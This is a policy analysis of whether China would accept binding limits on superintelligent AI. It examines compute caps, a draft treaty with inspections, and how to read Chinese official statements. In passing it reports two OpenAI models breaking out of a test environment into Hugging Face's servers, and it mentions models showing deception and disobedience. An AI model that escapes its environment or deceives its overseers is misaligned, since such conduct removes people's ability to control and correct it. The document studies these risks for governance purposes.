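# Would China's leadership accept binding limits on superintelligent AI? The evidence and how to weigh it

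## The objection that China would not comply, and the limits at issue

Since 2023, researchers and campaigners have drafted several proposals for governments to stop anyone from building AI far more capable than people. A common objection is that such limits are futile because China would either refuse them or accept them and cheat. The United States and China lead the field, so a rule that held back only one of them would pass the lead to the other. The strength of the objection depends partly on what China's leaders want and partly on which limit is proposed. Beijing would give up almost nothing by agreeing to a yearly meeting of officials, but a great deal by accepting a ban with American inspectors inside Chinese data centres.

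### The basic terms

Superintelligence is AI that substantially exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. (President Trump uses "super intelligence" differently, as a new name for AI in general.) Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches humans across most cognitive tasks. Recursive self-improvement is AI doing the research that produces its more capable successors, and an intelligence explosion is the rapid rise in capability this might cause. AI already does part of that research. Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, said in June 2026 that Claude accounted for more than 80% of the code contributed to the company's codebase (Quartz, 2026). Advocates of a limit worry most about loss of control, in Chinese *shikong*, which means AI acting outside human direction in a way people cannot correct.

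Compute is the computing power available for training and running AI models. Developers train a model by adjusting billions of numerical parameters against large amounts of data, usually on thousands of specialised chips. They measure the work in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its treaty proposal, about 30 models had taken more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train by 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-4 was the first. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is an American non-profit that wants an international halt.

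Compute matters to treaty drafters because chips are physical objects that a few firms make and inspectors can count. Washington already restricts China's access to compute through export controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. Trained models are much harder to contain. Once an open-weight model is released, anyone can download, run and modify it, and nobody can recall it.

### Four kinds of commitment

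The least demanding commitment is a dialogue or a channel for reporting incidents. Officials agree to meet, or to contact each other when something goes wrong, but both countries remain free to build whatever AI systems they want.

A red line rules out a particular behaviour, such as AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids or leaving the launch of nuclear weapons to a machine. A state can respect a red line while racing towards superintelligence. Outsiders may also find compliance hard to verify, since there is nothing to detect until somebody commits the forbidden act.

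A cap limits a quantity, usually training compute. Miotti and Wasil (2023) drafted an early version in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, borrowing from the nuclear non-proliferation and chemical weapons treaties. Member states would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the cap. Ordinary legislation already includes compute thresholds, but treaty proposals generally set them lower, according to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of such proposals. A cap is easier to check than a red line, but compute is only a proxy for capability, and better methods let developers get more capability from the same compute each year.

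The heaviest commitment is a ban on superintelligence, with inspections. It includes a cap and adds controls on research, chip factories and how existing chips are used.

Only the cap and the prohibition are binding limits here, meaning commitments in law or treaty not to develop AI beyond a stated point. Evidence about one kind of commitment is a poor guide to another. China's willingness to hold talks is weak evidence that it would accept a cap, and if it refused foreign inspectors, it might still accept a cap that each side checked by satellite and other intelligence.

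### A worked-out prohibition

The most detailed proposal of the heaviest kind is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from MIRI's Technical Governance Team. Published in November 2025, it contains a full treaty text with fifteen articles and a commentary on each. No government has adopted it, but it shows what "China would have to comply" could mean in practice.

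The text defines superintelligence as any AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can measure that ability before training a system, so the working rules are compute thresholds.

| Training compute | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Under 10²² FLOP | No report or approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report with code and data; written approval from US and Chinese inspectors on site |
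| Over 10²³ FLOP of further training on an existing model | Banned |
| Over 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |

These numbers are low. DeepSeek, one of China's leading laboratories, used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train its V3 model, three times the ban level. Scher and colleagues count 50 to 100 models above the ban level by mid-2025. Their proposal would let people keep using those models but forbid any new training above that level.

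To make the thresholds enforceable, the draft covers every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. The cutoff is set there because, at a realistic but optimistic speed, 16 H100s take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, so someone cheating with a small hidden cluster would make slow progress.

China's duties under the text would be heavy. Within 120 days it would have to find all such clusters on its territory, move them into declared facilities and hand over a register of locations, quantities and serial numbers. It would have to accept continuous monitoring at those facilities, and American inspectors could withhold approval from any mid-sized Chinese training run. It would have to ban research that makes AI training much more efficient. The draft's restrictions on developing better AI chips and ways to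 manufacture them would hinder China's effort to replace the chips it cannot get because of export controls. American officials could interview Chinese researchers, and other members would offer asylum to Chinese whistleblowers. As a last resort, a member could sabotage or bomb a facility that was building superintelligence, and all members, including the target, would agree in advance not to retaliate against a measured attack.

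China would get something in return for accepting limits. At first, only the United States and China would sit on the treaty's governing council, which would decide by consensus. Chinese inspectors would have to approve American training runs in the same way. Sales of AI chips between members would carry a presumption of approval, reversing current American policy. Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American lead among the drawbacks of their plan.

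Members may request a short-notice "challenge inspection" of a suspected site, up to 20 a year in any one country, but the council must approve each one by consensus. China could therefore veto an inspection of its own territory, and so could the United States. If either did, the other would have to rely on its own intelligence. Scher and colleagues think sites with the computing power of 100,000 H100 chips are hard to hide and that intelligence services could probably find those with 10,000. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect detection to become quite difficult below 100.

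The draft assumes that policing training is enough, because Scher and colleagues judged in 2025 that existing models could not yet do much to advance AI research by themselves. They warned that once models could automate much of the research, inspectors would also have to monitor what finished models were doing, which is more invasive. Writing code is only part of research, but Anthropic's 80% figure came just seven months after the draft. The draft's assumption is now dated, and a treaty negotiated today would probably have to allow more intrusive inspection of Chinese data centres than this one does.

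Scher and colleagues also do not expect anyone to sign the whole text at once. An appendix outlines a sequence that starts with a joint declaration and a promise not to strike first with AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, followed by secure channels and advance notice of large training runs, and only then verified limits. If China refused the final text in 2026, that would be little evidence about whether it would accept the early steps.

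### Three claims inside the objection

"China would not comply" can mean that Beijing would not sign, that it would sign and cheat, or that it would sign only on terms others reject. People conflate these claims, although the evidence for each is different.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has made the most prominent claim that China would refuse limits. He wrote in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that if companies in democracies stopped developing AI, "authoritarian countries would simply keep going". His reasons were the technology's economic and military value and the lack of "any meaningful enforcement mechanism". The first is a reason to expect China to refuse limits, while the second is mainly a reason to expect it to cheat on them. Better inspection could in principle solve the problem of cheating, but it would not make a government sign an agreement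 it does not want. Testing the claim that China would refuse therefore requires looking at what its leadership says, builds and restricts at home.

One form of the objection is that China might sign an agreement and then cheat. *Before parity*, a China Books Review article about the American lead in frontier models, argues that China's record of espionage and of planting cyberweapons in advance "sets a high barrier for trust on AI safety". The relevant evidence is how China has behaved under earlier treaties and how well others could detect a violation. Distrust is also mutual, and Scher and colleagues reject a system of voluntary declarations because they expect each government to assume that the other is hiding chips.

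The claim about terms depends on what each side would demand, and published proposals are already far apart. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, from June 2026, proposed a coalition of democracies whose members would share chips and chipmaking equipment with each other and deny them to adversaries, with tighter export controls on China. A 2025 opinion article in the South China Morning Post, written after Washington and Beijing had cut their tariffs, called instead for a treaty under which both countries would govern compute "on equal terms", replacing the controls that America imposes alone. If Beijing insists on equal access to chips and Washington refuses, there will be no treaty, and each government will be able to blame the other.

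Amodei's position moved during 2026. In June, Anthropic stated that a credible slowdown would need well-resourced laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions, each able to verify the others. A centre at Fudan University in Shanghai read this as a plan that could work only if both the United States and China took part. By September, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that "we must slow the pace" of capability gains, while still warning that not building the technology might place it in the hands of authoritarian powers. The leaders of OpenAI and other companies made new commitments at about the same time, which experts assessed in the Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026). Betz's *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (2026) reported that Amodei backed a pause in December, on the condition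 that it was a verifiable global freeze that included China.

In January, Amodei assumed that China would refuse. By December, he had made China's participation a condition of his support, and someone could test that condition by making China an offer. The change may not commit him to much, because he runs one of the companies that a freeze would stop, and it is easy to support a freeze on a condition that most people expect will not be met. Chinese officials who endorse restraint on condition that America goes first may also be committing themselves to little.

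### What advocates of a treaty reply

Max Tegmark, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2025 Superintelligence Statement calling for a prohibition, disputes the claim that China would refuse limits. He argues that China and the United States would each stop uncontrollable AI at home even without a treaty. In his view, the Chinese Communist Party has no interest in letting a Chinese company build something that would remove the party from power, and the American government has no interest in the equivalent. The two countries would then share an interest in stopping such AI everywhere else. Tegmark thinks this has not happened because leaders in both capitals have not yet understood the danger.

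The argument depends on how likely a government thinks loss of control is, and how bad it would be compared with winning. Suppose a government values sole possession of a controllable superintelligence at *W*, counts the harm from loss of control as *C*, and gives loss of control a probability *p*. If its rival has stopped, racing on alone is worth (1 − *p*)*W* − *pC* and stopping is worth zero, so racing is better only if *p* is below *W*/(*W* + *C*). A government that thinks loss of control is ten times as bad as winning is good should stop once *p* passes 1/11, or about 9%. Scher and colleagues report that many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10%, so a leadership that believed those experts would be close to that threshold, while one that thought the risk negligible would race.

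If the rival has not stopped, the danger exists whatever the government does, and stopping adds the risk of defeat. Even a frightened government will then keep racing until it can see that the other has stopped. So Tegmark's reply weakens the claim that China would refuse, provided Beijing comes to share the fear, but it does not reduce the need for verification. The argument's stronger claim, that each state would stop at home without any deal, also assumes that a country's own laboratories add enough danger to outweigh the disadvantage of falling behind.

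Another reply is that the objection often mistakes the proposal for a pause by America alone. In *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a satirical dialogue on the widely read blog Astral Codex Ten, a supporter keeps proposing a mutual, inspected pause, and an opponent keeps answering that America must not pause alone. The supporter points out that almost nobody wants that. PauseAI, the largest activist group, asks for a treaty that "also needs to be signed by China". David Krueger, the keynote speaker at a recent round of protests, describes a sequence in which company leaders agree to a conditional pause, then the United States and China do, then everyone else. Scher and colleagues agree with the objectors about a pause by one country. They estimated in 2025 that if America halted, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months.

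"Conditional" has two meanings in this debate. For Krueger and PauseAI, the condition is that the other side also stops. The treaty in the South China Morning Post article would restrict development only if models came close to posing a global threat, such as loss of control. This second kind of treaty is easier to sign because the two governments give up nothing on the day they sign, but it is harder to rely on because they would have to agree that the threat was close just when they had the most to lose by stopping.

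This reply answers objections to a one-sided pause, but it does not show that China would accept a mutual one. The supporter in the dialogue concedes this, and argues only that America should offer a mutual pause and prepare a framework for use after a serious warning. The supporter adds that China has more reason than America to want a pause because China is behind. This argument depends on the gap in computing power.

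### Who decides in Beijing

Any binding limit would need a decision at the top of the Chinese Communist Party. Xi Jinping is the party's general secretary, the state president and the chairman of the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. He also leads the seven-member Politburo Standing Committee, the party's highest decision-making group. The State Council, China's cabinet, sits below the committee and turns its decisions into policy. Further down, the foreign ministry negotiates and speaks abroad, the Cyberspace Administration (which is also a party office) writes and enforces the rules for public AI services, the science ministry steers research, and the industry ministry looks after the manufacturers and telecoms firms that a cap on compute would hurt. Their interests differ. The foreign ministry can endorse a principle at the United Nations without giving anything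 up, while the industry ministry would have to tell Huawei that it may not design a faster chip. None of these bodies could admit foreign inspectors to a military data centre, because the armed forces answer to Xi's commission and not to the State Council.

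## How to judge the authority of a Chinese statement

Xi and the Standing Committee would make any decision on a binding limit, but most of the Chinese statements quoted in this debate come from others, such as diplomats, journal contributors or professors. These statements can also seem to contradict each other. On 14 September 2026, *Chinese Government Dismisses Tech Billionaire Calls for an AI Slowdown as "Fear-Mongering"* (Wilkins, 2026) described Beijing brushing off American warnings in three sentences. The same day, *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that Chinese policymakers had been preparing for some of the same risks. Both reports can be accurate. Four tests help a reader decide how much weight to give a statement: who is speaking, to whom, how specific the statement is, and what the speaker stands to lose by making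 it.

### Who is speaking

Xi's own words and the documents of the Central Committee carry the most weight. The committee has about 200 full members, and the leadership announces its main decisions in the committee's name. The premier and the State Council rank next, followed in order by the ministries, the Party's journals and newspapers, state think tanks, and individual scientists. A professor's warning shows what one Chinese expert believes and feels able to say in public, but it is weak evidence of what the government would sign.

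The form of a statement matters even when the speaker is Xi. In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a set of expert comments on Xi's July 2026 speech in Shanghai, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies points out that Xi's richest earlier remarks on AI came in Politburo study sessions. The Shanghai speech was public, but outsiders saw only summaries of those sessions, and whoever writes a summary chooses what to leave out.

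With the Party press, the common mistake is to treat the outlet as the author. *Qiushi* ("Seeking Truth") is the Central Committee's theory journal. It prints Xi's speeches, but also essays by officials and academics of much lower rank, and its website carries material from elsewhere. Four pieces that appeared on the site in 2026 show the range:

- On 19 July, two days after Xi's speech, came the *Qiushi* website's *让人工智能这匹千里马既跑得快又跑得稳* (2026) ("Let the swift horse of AI run both fast and steadily"). The byline was "*Qiushi* website commentator", a house signature, so the editors were speaking for the site.
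- On 24 July came Zhong Yan's *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (2026) ("Who takes the blame if AI slips out of control?"). Zhong Yan could be a person or a pen name. Party newspapers run regular columns under collective pen names, such as Ren Zhongping at the People's Daily.
- On 1 December came Zhang Hongshi's *加快构建安全可控的人工智能发展体系* (2026) ("Speed up the building of a safe and controllable system for AI development"). Zhang heads the Guangxi Academy of Social Sciences, a provincial institute, and wrote the article for the People's Daily. Quoting it as the view of *Qiushi* would promote a provincial academic to the Party centre.
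- In June came Red Flag Manuscript's *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* (2026) ("The stronger AI gets, what do we need more?"), from a sister journal. Its editors presented essays by three invited scholars "for readers' reference", which leaves the opinions with the scholars.

The writers disagree. One of the three scholars, Yang Jianlei, described panic about machines replacing people as a fog caused by ignorance of the technology, and warned that it could lead to strategic misjudgement. Six weeks later, Zhong wrote that more and more people regard loss of control as a real risk. A reader who found only one of these statements could mistake it for "the Party's view".

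### Who is listening

Leaders who want officials to do something have to tell them what it is, so a text for Party cadres is fairly good evidence of what the leadership wants. A speech to foreigners is weaker evidence, because it may be meant mainly to win them over. Xi's lines about respecting other civilisations were meant to appeal to most countries, which have no leading AI laboratory. Johanna Costigan, also writing for DigiChina, notes that American policymakers were not the intended audience.

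Some statements address both domestic and foreign audiences. Arcesati says that Xi, speaking in Shanghai, addressed "both the nation and the world". Samm Sacks of New America, who attended the conference, observed that Chinese companies treat such speeches as guidance about policy. Xi's words there deserve more weight than the same words from an ambassador in New York.

This test also makes hostile statements weaker evidence. The September dismissal was a reply to American executives, one of whom, Amodei, had proposed tighter export controls on China three months earlier. Beijing had reason to rebuff them whatever it thought of the danger. The Straits Times opinion column *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) offers another explanation, that Beijing's more immediate fear is of people using AI to tear society apart. Either way, the dismissal is weak evidence that Beijing would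 refuse a mutual limit, since nobody had offered it one.

The audience for a statement can partly make up for the speaker's low rank. In January 2026 the People's Daily printed Peng and Zeng's *为何全球关注超级人工智能* (2026) ("Why the world is paying attention to super AI"), a dialogue on superintelligence between one of the paper's staff commentators and the scientist Zeng Yi. Zeng cannot commit the government to anything, but the editors of the Party's main newspaper chose to put the subject before domestic readers. That is more informative than Zeng raising it at a meeting abroad.

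### How specific the statement is, and what it costs

No government favours AI that escapes human control, so a promise to keep AI under control rules out very little. A specific statement names a quantity, a deadline, a duty or somebody with the power to enforce it. Zhang's article offers some detail of this kind, recommending close monitoring, audit trails and human backup for high-risk systems, legal controls on which high-risk applications may enter use, and a "negative list" to mark red lines. These measures concern how companies build and deploy systems, and none caps capability or compute. Zhang supports international cooperation on the condition that China protects its national security and development interests, which is broad enough to excuse almost any refusal.

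A statement is more credible if making it would hurt someone who did not mean it. For Beijing, that could be a statement that restricts Chinese companies, contradicts an existing policy or makes a promise that Washington could hold it to. Most Chinese statements about AI safety do none of these things, and some bring a benefit. Zhong, for example, made an argument that a Chinese writer can make without losing anything. Writing about an incident in July 2026, when two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, Zhong argued that American neglect of safety was very likely to send AI off the rails, but that refusing to develop the technology was "by no means" the right response.

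In the DigiChina collection, Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group describes a commercial motive. As Chinese models catch up with American ones, China's leaders have more reason to show foreign customers that they share their worries. Lu still sees a meaningful change, because safety used to come at the bottom of leaders' remarks and Xi gave it a prominent place. But a leadership trying to sell models abroad would be as likely to do this as one preparing to accept limits, so the change doesn't help us tell which explanation is right.

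### Translation traps

The word *anquan* (安全) means both safety and security. *以高水平安全护航人工智能高质量发展* ("Escort high-quality AI development with high-level *anquan*", People's Daily, 2026) opens by calling AI a key variable for *guojia anquan* (national security), then praises Xi for attending to both AI development and *anquan*. Translating the second *anquan* as "AI safety" turns a sentence largely about protecting the state into one about dangerous models. In July, Xi spoke of an *anquan dixian*, a safety or security "bottom line", which the official English version translates as "the line of security". A translator who worked on AI risk would probably have written "safety", which would also be correct.

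"Controllable" (*kekong*, 可控) is even harder to interpret. According to Arcesati, it can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. The third sense is common in industrial policy, usually in the phrase *zizhu kekong*, "independent and controllable". In the Red Flag Manuscript essay, Yang called for a computing base that is "secure, independent and controllable". In context, this means chips and software whose supply foreigners cannot cut off, though an English reader could mistake it for a safety standard. Yang's phrase is therefore an argument for building more Chinese compute, which is close to the opposite of a cap.

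*Shikong* (失控), loss of control, is harder to misread. Arcesati calls the July speech the first known occasion on which Xi used it about AI specifically, after a warning in January about future technologies in general. She doubts, though, that Chinese leaders have in mind what Western researchers call alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intended. Xi's distinction between "inherent" and "secondary" risks hints that they might, since an inherent risk could be a flaw in the model's design. But Zhang's later article lists false answers, misused data and deepfakes as inherent risks or risks of application, and places the harm from systems going out of control among the secondary ones. A provincial academic cannot settle what Xi meant, but Zhang's list shows that the phrase has no agreed technical meaning, even among writers who quote it approvingly.

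American statements can also cause confusion. When Trump and Xi met in September 2026, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", and CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported the White House's claim that the two leaders had agreed on that term for AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, and the Chinese one uses "AI Dialogue" throughout. A reader with only the American version could believe that the two governments had opened negotiations on superintelligence, when they had agreed to talk about AI.

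### The *Qiushi* article of November 2026

Around 16 November 2026, *Qiushi* published an article that warned that AI could threaten human survival. According to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), the article described how AI might develop goals at odds with human expectations during an "intelligence explosion" (*zhineng baofa*, 智能爆发).

Matt Sheehan, an American specialist on Chinese AI policy, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in so authoritative an outlet. Earlier material also suggests a change. In July, Zhong had mentioned a threat to human survival on *Qiushi*'s website, but as Elon Musk's opinion. An essay in the journal itself that month, published the day before Xi's speech, dealt with preserving human judgement and power in the age of AI, a concern that Arcesati contrasted with Western fears about superintelligence.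 Four months later, the journal printed a warning similar to those of Western safety researchers.

The article may instead be giving the journal's own view, not announcing a change of policy. It also does not call for slowing down, as jacquesthibs notes.

The article carries more authority than a newspaper column or a think-tank paper, and less than a speech by Xi or a Central Committee document. Its exact rank depends on the byline. An article by the journal's editorial department would carry the institution's authority, one by a minister would carry the ministry's, and one by a professor would carry very little. Until a reader has checked the byline and the recommendations in the Chinese original, it is safer to treat the text as a journal article with no known policy attached.

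The *Qiushi* article's audience is a stronger sign of authority, because the journal is written for Party officials. The article came out three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, but *Qiushi* is published on the 1st and 16th of every month, so the timing doesn't necessarily mean that Beijing was preparing for a deal.

The meaning of *zhineng baofa* affects how much the article concedes. *Baofa* describes a volcano erupting or an epidemic breaking out, while the word for a bomb going off is *baozha*, so some Chinese readers take the phrase loosely, as a "burst" of intelligence, meaning that AI is advancing very fast. The stricter translation is "intelligence explosion", the result of recursive self-improvement. A leadership that believed in an intelligence explosion would have a reason to agree to limits early, whereas one that expected only rapid progress could wait. The stricter sense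 seems more likely because the passage goes on to discuss AI forming its own goals, but the passage warns about survival under either translation.

The article is in tension with the June essay's dismissal of public fears, so someone at the journal was willing to print a less comfortable view. However, the article doesn't commit anyone to anything.

Readers can also check whether others repeat the new language, since lower-ranking writers usually copy a formula once the leadership adopts it. Zhang's article appeared about two weeks later on *Qiushi*'s own website, and it quotes Xi's July phrases at length without mentioning human survival. Two weeks is a short time, and Zhang may have written the piece earlier, but the July wording still appeared to be standard at the start of December.

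The article is therefore useful evidence on one part of the objection, whether Beijing takes loss of control seriously. Tegmark's argument that China would stop for its own sake depends on this, and editors at the Party's central journal now treat the worst version of that risk as fit for officials to read about. The article offers almost no evidence on whether China would sign a cap.

### MIRI's collection of favourable statements

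Advocates of a treaty often present many Chinese statements together. For example, MIRI's three-page memo *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (July 2026) lists statements that, in MIRI's view, show a Chinese desire to coordinate. MIRI added one item in an October 2026 update.

| Who is speaking | Items in July | Items in October | Nearest thing to a limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top leaders (Xi, Premier Li Qiang, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang) | 4 | 4 | AI should not control nuclear weapons |
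| Diplomats and official texts | 3 | 4 | People should be able to "press the stop button" |
| Scientists, scholars and their institutes | 5 | 5 | A signature on a 2023 letter calling for a pause |

No official item in either version includes a proposal to cap AI development or ban superintelligence. The nuclear statement, which Xi made with President Biden in 2024, sets a red line for only one use of AI. China's ambassador to the United Nations, who spoke of a "stop button" in 2023, wanted humanity to be able to stop AI at critical moments but did not promise that China would use that ability. The other officials call for rules, frameworks, monitoring or an international institution, but don't say what any of these would forbid. The pause letter is the only item that includes a request to stop building AI, and Zeng Yi signed it as an individual.

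The five scientific items are also less independent than they look, because Zeng appears in four of them. Those four include the entry on CnAISDA, the association that serves as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes, and an item in which Andrew Yao, a prominent computer scientist, also appears.

All seven official items in the July version come from international settings, such as the United Nations, Davos, a British-hosted summit and a meeting with an American president. Only Xi's Shanghai speech was clearly meant for listeners at home as well. The October addition is better in this respect because it comes from TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity and AI standards, and many of its likely readers are Chinese companies and regulators. In September 2026 the committee wrote that AI was showing a self-accelerating trend that included recursive self-improvement,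 and it named deception and disobedience among the risks of models, but it asked only for "attention and vigilance". TC260 ranks far below Xi, but its text is more precise than anything the leaders say in the memo. It also makes the stricter translation of *zhineng baofa* more plausible, since an official body had described the mechanism two months before *Qiushi* used the phrase.

MIRI corrected one overstatement between the July and October versions of the memo. The July version introduced Xi's speech as a warning that AI "could escape human control". In the official translation, Xi called for precautions, saying that governments must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". The October version drops the inaccurate introduction and keeps the quotation.

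The selection is one-sided, as the title makes clear. The update omits Beijing's "fear-mongering" reply, which came a month earlier. The memo's opening claim that China has signalled willingness to engage since at least 2017 is based on a national plan best known for its goal of making China the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030.

This does not make the memo evidence for the objection. The officials it quotes neither endorse nor reject a cap, and a government has little reason to volunteer a limit that its stronger rival has never offered. We would expect the same silence from a leadership that would refuse a cap and from one waiting to hear the terms.

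## What China's government has said and signed on AI governance

Most of what China's government has said and signed about governing AI is in eleven official texts, dated from July 2023 to July 2026. Ten are speeches, declarations, plans or Party documents. The other is the treaty founding the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which sets no limit on what anyone may build.

Speeches and plans can still contain duties. A clause creates a duty if it says who must do what, clearly enough that others could tell if it wasn't done. Most clauses in these texts are aspirations, such as those that begin "we should" and end by naming a general good.

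### The texts of 2023

The UN Security Council held its first meeting on AI on 18 July 2023, and China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, used it to ask for a "stop button". In the passages MIRI quotes, Zhang also called for testing throughout an AI system's life and for countries to ensure that "risks beyond human control do not occur" and that machines do not kill autonomously. If taken literally, this duty would be hard to meet without banning some systems. But Zhang didn't name any systems to ban or say who would control the stop button.

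China Daily (2023) reported that in the same remarks Zhang called open cooperation the best path and opposed "exclusive clubs, decoupling and disconnection". Chinese diplomats use such phrases to refer to American restrictions on the technology trade. Zhang also wanted the UN to play a central coordinating role in setting guiding principles, according to the South China Morning Post's *China says AI should not become a 'runaway horse'*. Later Chinese texts for foreign audiences generally cover the same three themes of human control, access to technology and the UN.

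Three months later, on 18 October 2023, Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative at the Belt and Road Forum, a Beijing summit attended mainly by developing countries (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative*, 2023). The United States had tightened its controls on AI chips the day before.

The *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) opens by warning of "unpredictable risks" and asking countries to "put equal emphasis on development and security". It asks developers to keep AI under human control at all times. It also supports testing systems based on how risky they are and opposes "forming exclusive groups to obstruct other countries from developing AI", according to a summary by the law firm Akin Gump.

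The clause most relevant to a cap, near the end of the Initiative, calls for "equal rights, equal opportunities, and equal rules for all countries" in developing and governing AI, according to the copy posted by China's Ministry of Commerce. A cap that held Chinese companies below a level American companies had already passed would violate that principle, but the same cap for everyone might satisfy it. The Initiative also supports discussions at the UN about setting up an institution to govern AI. This commits China to very little, since the talks might never produce an institution, and any institution they did produce might have no powers.

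Two weeks later China signed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in Britain, along with the United States, 26 other countries and the European Union. It is the only one of the eleven texts that the United States also signed. The signatories accepted that the most capable models could cause serious and even catastrophic harm, whether intended or not, and mentioned problems of control that arise when a system's aims do not match human intent. They agreed to study the risks together and to develop domestic policies, which could differ from country to country, but they did not promise to slow AI development.

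At the follow-up meeting in Seoul in May 2024, ministers made a more demanding commitment, agreeing to work on identifying thresholds at which the risks from frontier AI would become severe. China attended but did not sign. That fits the view that Beijing will endorse a principle but withdraw when others begin to discuss numerical thresholds. However, governments decline to sign summit statements for many reasons, and China did not publicly explain its decision.

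### Instructions to officials, and a warning at Davos

In July 2024 the Central Committee held its Third Plenum, a meeting that traditionally sets economic policy, and adopted a long decision on reform. One clause instructs officials to set up a system for overseeing AI safety (or security, since *anquan* can mean either). Officials have until 2029 to finish all the reforms in the decision. Because the clause makes officials responsible for the work and has a deadline, it is closer to a duty than anything else in these texts except the treaty. It appears in a passage on public safety, near food and drug safety, biosecurity and cybersecurity. Elsewhere, the decision lists AI among the strategic industries that the state should develop.

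This is strong evidence that the leadership regards AI as a hazard that needs a regulator. However, the duty is entirely domestic, and a country can build a good oversight system and still train the largest models it can afford.

At Davos in January 2025, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang came closer than any other Chinese leader to describing the race itself as the danger. He warned that if countries allowed "this reckless competition" to continue, they would meet a "gray rhino", meaning an obvious threat that people ignore. He said China was ready to join discussions of "robust rules" under the UN, but he did not take the opportunity to offer mutual restraint. He also compared safety measures to the brakes on a car, arguing that a driver who doubts the brakes cannot accelerate with confidence. On this view, safety allows a country to develop AI quickly, rather than requiring it to stop.

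Xi held a Politburo study session on AI in April 2025. According to the published summary, he told officials that AI brought unprecedented opportunities and risks, and called for systems to monitor it, give early warning and respond to emergencies. He also told them to concentrate on mastering core technologies, including advanced chips and basic software. A government can consistently want both emergency plans for AI and more of its own chips. Only the second aim conflicts with a treaty such as the one Scher and colleagues drafted, which would restrict chip development.

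### The thirteen points of the 2025 Action Plan

Premier Li Qiang opened the World AI Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai on 26 July 2025. China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025) reports that he called for a global AI governance framework with broad consensus "as soon as possible" and proposed the organisation that became WAICO. He also complained about chip shortages and limits on the exchange of talent, and worried that AI might become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies.

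The government released the Global AI Governance Action Plan on the same day. It is a thirteen-point appeal to governments, companies, researchers and citizens everywhere, but it doesn't assign tasks or set dates for anyone.

The first three points encourage countries to seize the opportunities of AI, support innovation and spread the technology through industry, farming, health care and education. The fourth calls for faster construction of power supplies, networks and computing centres, with help for developing countries that lack them. A government preparing its partners for scarce compute would be unlikely to call for this, although a cap on training would still allow much of the construction, because data centres also run finished models. The fifth supports open-source communities, safety guidance for them, and sharing technical resources across borders.

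Points six to nine cover the supply of good data, energy use and the environment, technical standards, and the use of AI by public bodies. The point on standards would have the existing international standards organisations do the work, which would keep China on committees where it already has many experts.

The plan's tenth point, on safety, covers risk assessment, different rules for different levels of risk, testing, shared information about threats, emergency response, and research to make models easier to interpret. It also includes the call for "a widely recognized safety governance framework". Several of these proposals could become duties with little redrafting. For example, two governments could agree to report a certain kind of incident to each other within a day. But the plan does not specify which incidents to report, to whom or how quickly.

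The last three points support the UN's Global Digital Compact (a 2024 agreement on digital policy), training and assistance for developing countries, and a role for companies and civil society. One of the thirteen points is mainly about the danger of AI, and none describes an AI system that nobody should build.

### Xi's 2026 keynote, clause by clause

Xi gave the opening speech at the next WAIC, on 17 July 2026. In the speech, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi, 2026), he made four "observations", described China's policy, announced some pledges and closed with the sentence about loss of control.

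| Part of the speech | What Xi called for | Specific duty on China |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | Open source, sharing, and AI in old and new industries | None |
| Risk | Laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response; AI always under human control; opposition to "overstretching" national security | None |
| Civilisations | AI that respects cultural differences and reflects common human values | None |
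| Global governance | An important role for the UN, a framework based on consensus, and help for poorer countries | None |
| China's policy | Continual improvement of its laws, standards and ethical principles | No measure or date |
| Pledges | Support for AI in developing countries over five years | 5,000 training places, cooperation centres with six groups of countries, and a weather-warning system for 30 countries |
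| Closing | Precise and effective oversight, and measures "to forestall loss of control" | None |

The only pledges in Xi's speech that anyone could check concern aid. On risk, much of the speech repeated the April 2025 summary, which had already mentioned monitoring, early warning and emergency response and called for an early global framework. The demand for human control was already in the 2023 Initiative. The main addition was an explicit reference to loss of control, so the hopeful interpretation of the speech depends heavily on one sentence, though Xi chose to say it in public.

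The foreign ministry's summary, *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), leaves that sentence out. This is more likely to be ordinary editing than an attempt by diplomats to play the sentence down, because the summary also cuts most of the closing passage around it and keeps the demand that AI remain "always under human control".

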